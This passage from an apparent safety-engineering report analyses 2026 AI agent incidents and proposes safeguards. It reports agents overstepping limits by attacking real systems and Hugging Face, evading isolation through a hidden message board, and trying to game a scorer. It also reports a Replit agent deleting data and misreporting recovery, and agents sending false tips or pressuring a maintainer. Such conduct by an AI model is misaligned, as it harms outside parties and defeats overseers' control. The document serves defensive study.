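The transcripts contained the models' remarks about real systems. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic identified them only on 24 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The missing feedback was therefore both a check on the network before the tests began and a review of the transcripts.

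Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. That description fits the false belief at the start much better than it fits the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 fell short of the behaviour the company wants, whatever the model believed. The account of these incidents is Anthropic's own, published while the company was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

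An STPA could have caught the problem. One unsafe control action would be that the agent attacks a real system outside the exercise. An analyst who accepted the designers' belief that the network was sealed might have crossed this out, since a sealed network contains no real targets. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep such an entry even when a safeguard should make it impossible. The analyst would then have to ask how the network might turn out to be open, and one fairly ordinary answer is that two companies misunderstood who had closed it. The resulting requirement, to check every route to the internet before starting, is one of the measures that Anthropic now says could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

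Trial runs would have been a poor way to find the same problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of seeing no break-in during 1,000 trial runs would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.96$$

Some runs were riskier than others, since four of the six came from the same exercise. But a team that ran a few hundred trials and saw nothing go wrong would have learned very little about whether the network was closed.

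Hindsight makes some details look more predictable than they were. An analyst would have been unlikely to predict that a made-up company would share its name with a real company's web address, or that a security firm's scanner would pick up the harmful software. But nobody needed to predict either, because closing the route to the internet would have prevented both.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

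OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 it tested how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI confirms that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

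Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. These findings contradict an earlier report in Fortune (2026), published in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

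The investigators say they spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that those agents made mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, was also one of the two models behind the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They quote enough of the reasoning in the transcripts to make the general finding credible, but the exact percentages are less certain.

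The agents did hold one important false belief. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents had found another way to produce correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. With a more accurate process model, the agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone and submitted their illegitimate answers, and OpenAI would have had false test scores instead of a break-in.

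OpenAI's designers were wrong about how isolated the agents were. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. They could also use it to reach one another and, eventually, the internet.

Some people at OpenAI had found out about the message board well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI found | What happened next |
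|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service | OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
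| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence connecting the agents with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI writes that in early July, neither the message board's existence nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. So the feedback existed but did not reach the people who most needed it.

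The repairs also closed known routes without addressing the condition that made them dangerous. OpenAI removed a shared login, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and started again with an empty copy. On 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again, using only the permissions they already had for installing software. A constraint that no agent may read anything another agent has written would have covered both the old and new methods, though it would probably have required a separate copy of the service for each agent.

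Training had made matters worse. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of their environment that were supposed to be off limits, which is the "wrong reward" cause in Barrett and colleagues' catalogue. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply, and emptying the message board did not remove what the model had learned.

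Whether an ordinary STPA would have identified the hazard depends on how the analysts drew the diagram. Any analyst would have listed "an agent gains access to an outside system", since the isolation was meant to prevent that. Communication between agents is easier to miss. The agents were copies of a few models and were never supposed to interact, so an analyst would have good reason to draw them as one box, which can't show communication between them. Drawing two agents as separate boxes would make the path between them through the shared service easy to see.

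Even an analyst with two boxes would probably not have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work, or that some would risk their own tasks to get information for the rest. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. But the lack of precedent is an excuse only for the period before May. An analyst who had the internal team's observations in June would have needed to predict much less.

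### Sorting the cases

The companies' names don't sort these cases very well, because the agent's picture and the people's pictures changed during a single incident.

| Case | The agent's picture | People's picture | Who had the missing fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, the deletion | Not established | Lemkin did not expect the shared database | Replit |
| Replit, the claim about recovery | Wrong about backups | Lemkin nearly accepted the agent's claim | Replit |
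| Anthropic, at the start | Real targets were simulated | The same | Apparently nobody involved |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 later on | The target was real | Still wrong | The agent |
| OpenAI | Right about the attack, wrong about the scorer | Leaders did not grasp that agents were communicating | Some staff, and the agents |

The start of the Anthropic incidents comes closest to the case of an honest agent that lacks a fact. Neither the agent nor the designers represented the effect at first, which puts the case in that cell of the two-by-two table. Once Opus 4.7 had recognised the company as real, the case belonged in the cell where only the agent represents the effect. The claim about recovery partly matches, because the agent lacked a fact but also stated something it had no basis for. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't match at all.

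Investigators could miss these differences if they asked only about the agent. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish, among other things, which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Investigators using CAST would also ask who received each warning, who could have stopped the run and why continuing seemed reasonable at the time. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's own investigation, so their report cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

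### Judging the warnings afterwards

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would want to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing. If there had been hundreds, letting the run continue may have been a routine decision that turned out badly. But the responders had also established that agents in a supposedly isolated test were exchanging messages, which means a constraint had already failed. In STPA terms, letting the run continue in that context is an unsafe control action by the on-call staff, and an analyst could have listed it in advance without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

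OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an alert prevents an attack only if somebody stops the agents, and the alert of 27 June had not led anyone to do so. A more relevant change is OpenAI's new rule that teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

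A better test of foresight would use descriptions of these systems written before the incidents, mixed with descriptions of similar systems in which nothing went wrong. Analysts would have to say which systems could fail and how. Most safety engineers have probably read about the incidents by now, so their answers would not be a fair test of foresight. The training data of a language model trained before July 2026 would not include the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, so researchers could use one as the analyst for those cases, as long as nobody had rewritten the descriptions afterwards.

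Even this would cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic learned what to look for from another company's disclosure, which is how it found its three cases, up to three months after they happened. If an effect is missing from both the agent's and its designers' models of the system, no one reports it unless an outsider complains. Somebody therefore probably already had the missing fact more often in public incidents than in incidents overall.

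## Which safeguards work without the agent knowing about the effect?

In most of these incidents, somebody knew the missing fact, but it did not reach the agent or the people in charge in time. Designers can try to get such facts to the agent. They can also choose safeguards that work even when the agent lacks those facts, such as the copy rule, which forbids deletion unless a recoverable copy exists.

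The storage service has to enforce that rule, though. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions works only when the agent follows it, and Replit's agent didn't follow Lemkin's freeze. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), CrowdStrike, Elastic, Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum all told NIST, the US standards agency, that at least one layer of enforcement outside the model should be deterministic. Deterministic software always gives the same answer to the same request. Other respondents cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90% of the time. Those attackers adapted to the defences, so the figure doesn't measure how often an honest agent would break a rule by accident.

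### From a private appointment to two rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* uses a calendar agent to show how analysts can start with people's interests and derive rules that software can enforce. The agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague, Bob.

Doshi and colleagues start with two losses, a leak of the user's private information and late news for the other guests. They then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, decide which losses are worth addressing, and write two requirements:

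- An email about an event contains only the essentials (time, place, title and description). It leaves out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other guests.

A program can't check either of these, because it has no definition of "private" or "promptly". The next step is to turn them into specifications. The first becomes the rule about where information may go, which keeps an event's details, and anything derived from them, among its guests. In symbols, the agent may send message $m$ to recipient $r$ only if

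$$\forall e \in D(m):\ r \in G(e)\ \lor\ \text{approved}(e, r)$$

where $D(m)$ is the set of events that the message draws on, $G(e)$ is the guest list of event $e$, and the last term means that the user has agreed to share that event's details with $r$. Bob is not in $G(e)$ for the appointment, so an email to him that draws on it needs the user's approval.

The second requirement becomes a rule about the order of tool calls. Each call that updates an event must be followed directly by one email to every guest.

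The two rules can conflict. The agent chose 3 PM because the appointment had taken the original time, so the new time is arguably derived from the appointment. A strict reading of the first rule would then stop the agent from telling Bob the new time, but the second rule requires it to tell him. The natural solution is to treat the user's agreement to the new time as permission to share it, and the formal model has a step for releasing private data. Designers of a real system would still have to decide what counts as derived.

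The second rule also applies to update calls that fail, so Bob could get an email about a calendar change that was never made. Analysts working through the four ways a command can be unsafe would probably have noticed this, because "the agent sends the email when the update has failed" is an obvious entry in the second column of their table. The process Doshi and colleagues describe goes from losses to requirements without such a table.

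### Block, require, allow or ask

Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and applies the specifications in one of four ways.

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private data would go into an email |
| Require | Insists on a further call | Each guest must get an email after a change |
| Allow | Lets the call through without asking | The first email to each guest after a change |
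| Ask | Waits for the user's decision | Private information might belong in the email |

Developers choose how strict to be. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks every email once the agent has listed the events in the calendar. No details can leak by email, but the agent has to look at the calendar to find a clash, so it could never notify anyone about the changes it made. A looser policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Another allows only emails that follow an approved template. A template such as "our meeting has moved to [time]" has no place for a medical reason, but an agent restricted to it can't negotiate a new time with Bob. Negotiation was the reason for using an agent instead of ordinary scheduling software.

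The "ask" tier depends on the person who answers. People who get too many requests start approving them out of habit, so Doshi and colleagues want to ask only when the decision could lead to a loss. Asking works well for the calendar because the user knows the appointment is private. If the storage agent asked the platform team about the finance team's volume, the team would probably approve the deletion, since it doesn't know about the audit either.

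### The formal check and the labels it relies on

Doshi and colleagues did their formal check in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. With the rules in place, they found no leaks in any sequence of steps up to the set length. The agent could still notify guests, so the rules didn't prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

The check covers a description of the agent and its tools in which every message already has a correct privacy label. The software that would intercept calls in a real agent had not yet been built, so nobody has measured how many leaks it would stop or how many useful emails it would block.

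Assigning correct labels is probably the hardest part. Once the appointment's title enters the text that the language model works from, it could influence anything the model writes afterwards. Software can safely mark all later output as private, but it will soon block almost everything. It would block less if it guessed which inputs influenced each sentence, though it may then let a leak through.

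Somebody also has to supply the labels. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that has only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what the tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The software could then block private data from going to any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is marked "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but for tools from an open market it might need approved vendors or some form of certification.

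In STPA terms, the intercepting software is another controller, and the labels are its process model. If a label is wrong, the software will let a harmful call through every time. It therefore helps to take labels from facts the system already stores, such as a guest list. Somebody would have to judge the content to apply a label such as "contains personal information", which brings back the problem the rules were supposed to avoid.

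### Making actions reversible

Designers can guard against effects that nobody has named by making actions easier to undo, slowing them down, or limiting what the agent can reach. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents in May with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The AI company TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

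Suppose the storage service keeps deleted volumes recoverable for $W$ days. The data are safe if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{react}} \leq W$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is how long it takes somebody to miss the data and $t_{\text{react}}$ is how long it takes them to get through to the platform team. The finance team reads its volume once a quarter. If $W$ is 30 days and the deletion falls on a random day, the team finds out in time with a probability of about $30/91$, or one in three, even if it reacts at once. A period of 13 months would cover the finance team and anyone who reads their data once a year.

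If the agent deletes 2 terabytes a day, the company has to keep 60 terabytes of deleted data with a 30-day retention period and 790 with a 13-month one. With the longer period, the deletions would free no space for more than a year unless the company moved the data to cheaper storage. Keeping everything for 13 months could also break the law if a customer has asked the company to erase her data.

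Backups help only if the agent's commands can't reach them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A rule that allowed deletion only when a backup existed would have allowed this one, because the backups were still there when the rule checked.

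### Delay and limited permissions

A delay before an action is useful only if the people affected can notice something during it. Google's program held a quota cut for several weeks, but nobody received a message about it. The storage service could disconnect a volume and wait 13 months before deleting it. If the finance team tries to read its records in that time, it gets an error and complains, even if nobody knew beforehand that the team existed.

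Administrators sometimes call this a scream test. It turns a permanent loss into an interruption, which may still be serious if the team discovers it on the day of the audit. A program that skips missing files without raising an error will give no warning.

Limited permissions reduce the damage an agent can do. With a cap of five deletions a day, an agent with a mistaken rule will have deleted at most five volumes if someone notices the next morning. The cap helps little if nobody notices for months. If the first complaint comes after 91 days, the agent could have deleted 455 volumes. Companies can also limit where the agent may delete, for example only in areas for temporary files. They usually can't take away the delete command, because the agent needs it to do its job.

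None of this does much about disclosures, because moving the meeting back doesn't make Bob forget the appointment he read about. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Anthropic could retract the tip but could not undo anything officers had already done because of it. Holding messages for a few minutes helps if somebody who would recognise the problem reads them in that time. Otherwise, designers have to prevent the disclosure, so messages need the stricter tiers of enforcement more than deletions do.

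### Watching the assumptions

All these safeguards rest on assumptions, for example that the backups are out of the agent's reach, or that everyone who needs a volume reads it at least once every 13 months. An assumption that holds when the agent goes into service can be false a year later, as happened with an assumption about pacemakers when doctors started using them in children.

Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of their handbook to leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. They derive these indicators from the assumptions behind the hazard analysis. For each assumption, analysts record what would show that it is failing and what people should do then. Companies often use general figures instead, such as the number of minor injuries, but those can improve while the risk of a major accident grows.

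Leveson's earlier work on the subject takes three terms from assumption-based planning, a method for making long-term plans. A shaping action helps keep an assumption true, such as blocking the creation of a volume until a team has registered as its owner. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, as the 13-month recovery period does. A signpost is an event that should make people check the assumption again, such as a merger. Leveson also recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, rather than estimating how likely it is to fail. This seems sensible for AI agents, because nobody has the data for a good estimate.

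Here is how one entry for the storage agent might look.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Everyone who depends on a volume has read it in the past 13 months, so the access records show whom to ask |
| What relies on it | The rule that teams must confirm before a deletion [H-1, L-1] |
| Check | Each quarter, the platform team picks 50 volumes that nobody has read for 13 months and sends every department a plain description of them |
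| Warning signal | A department says that it needs one of the volumes |
| Who responds | The storage manager, or a named deputy |
| Response | Suspend the agent's permission to delete unread volumes the same day, then find out why the records missed the department |
| Check early if | The company merges with another, changes its audit schedule or replaces the agent's model |

The check asks people rather than the access records, because the records can't reveal their own gaps. It also comes before any loss, unlike a complaint about missing data. If 2% of unread volumes have a user whom the records miss, and people recognise their own data, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 is

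$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

After two quarters it is about 0.87. So one quiet quarter is weak evidence that the assumption holds.

Analysts can only monitor the assumptions they have noticed. The storage agent's original design depended on nobody needing a volume without an attached service, and its designers probably never recognized this as an assumption. One way to find such assumptions is to write a reason next to every context marked as safe. In the four-row table without unlisted users, the row with no service and no copy was marked safe, and the only possible reason is that nobody else needs the data. An analyst who had to write that reason down might ask what evidence supports it.

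### Measuring whether safeguards still work

Carlucci and colleagues make a related point about AI companies. A published safety framework can show that a company reviews its agents' code, but not whether the reviews are as careful as they were a year ago. They suggest that auditors look at figures such as these, collected regularly:

- how much of the agents' activity the company monitors
- how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention
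- how much code the agents write compared with what reviewers can handle, along with the quality of a sample of reviews
- how many exceptions to permissions and other restrictions exist, and how old they are

Each figure tests an assumption, but a poorly chosen summary can easily hide a problem. Suppose a company handles 99 alerts in 10 minutes each and leaves one unanswered for three days. The median is 10 minutes and the average is 53, and neither shows that an agent could have carried on for three days after software detected a problem. Similarly, reporting that 95% of sessions are monitored can hide the fact that the other 5% are the ones with special permissions.

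The second figure is also measured only from the alert. If neither the agent nor its monitors represent an effect, there may be no alert for months, as with the tip to the police. A company should therefore also record how long each problem had existed when somebody found it, including problems that outsiders reported.

Detailed figures could help an attacker find weak points, so Carlucci and colleagues would publish only totals or redacted versions and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. They write that current AI regulation generally doesn't require this kind of disclosure. NIST (2026) reported in March, after three workshops and a literature review, that people had repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

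### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say that companies deploying such agents may also find it useful. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

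The first practice lists ten technical measures, and only one of them, giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, depends on the agent's understanding. Most of the others restrict or stop the agent from outside. They include giving agents access only to what their tasks require, using each computing environment only once where possible, limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible to a strict list of permitted destinations. The limit on communication is close to the constraint that OpenAI's tests lacked in July. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

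According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices recommend that organisations carry out a structured risk assessment before training, evaluation or deployment, and go ahead only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. Organisations should also place "canaries", tripwires that only an agent outside its permitted area would set off. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail as well as agents that misbehave. This is a good rule because a broken monitor produces no alerts, just as a working one produces none when the agent behaves well.

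Automatic shutdown also deals with correct orders that arrive too late. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. More than 400 people took part in the May 2026 workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Before restarting agents after an incident, an organisation should check that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay tests only the route the agent took the first time, so the organisation should also test other ways of breaking the same constraint. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages by a new route one day after its cyber evaluations resumed.

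The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the practices are written for AI developers, although about half of the recent incidents reached an outside party. He also points out that the list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act. The first objection is only partly fair, since under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised. But the practices give a company that has never trained an agent little help with noticing someone else's agent.

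### Learning from near misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one. The agencies ask organisations to share information about both.

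The finance team's loss would not fit this definition well. The company told the agent to delete unneeded volumes and gave it permission, and the agent broke no rule. The deletion might count if the definition's "implicit" policies cover the wish that nobody lose data they need. A company that records only control incidents could easily overlook harm done by an agent that stayed within its instructions.

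When an agent causes harm it cannot see, the most useful record may be a request to restore something. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume, and the finance team asks for it back and gets it the same day. Nothing is lost, and the platform team has learned about a user it had not listed. It can add the finance team to its inventory, look for other volumes that people read only for audits, and correct the assumption behind the deletion. If the platform team only restores the volume and closes the request, the agent may delete it again.

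Blocked attempts are another source of information. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, which would include blocked attempts. If the copy rule stops 40 deletions in a month, someone should find out why the agent tried to delete data that nobody could restore. The number alone doesn't show the cause, since it could rise because the agent has become careless or because the backups have stopped working.

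The UK's AI Security Institute had a more dramatic near miss in July 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to insert harmful code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a failure rate for ordinary products. Investigators found no resulting harm, but in the case of the harmful code this was partly because the maintainer did his job well, and designers should not count a stranger's diligence as a safeguard.

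The article proposes recording the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, how people detected and stopped it, whom it affected, and under what conditions work resumed. The record should separate observed behaviour from theories about the agent's intent, and should not rely on the agent's own explanation. This applies even to honest agents, since the storage agent would sincerely report that its deletion had affected nobody.

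### Safety cases

If leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts, somebody has to give them reasons. In some industries, such as nuclear power, operators do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A hazard analysis can identify the hazards the argument must address and the assumptions it depends on.

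Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In STPA, analysts instead look for ways the system could cause a loss. This difference affects which tests people think of. For example, the platform team might claim that the storage agent can't destroy needed data, and support this with 200 successful restores from randomly chosen backups. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

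The larger problem is that the team restored copies of volumes that still existed. If deleting a volume also deletes its backups, all 200 tests would succeed even though the claim is false. An analyst who asked how the copy rule could fail would have the team delete a test volume with the agent's permissions and then try to restore it.
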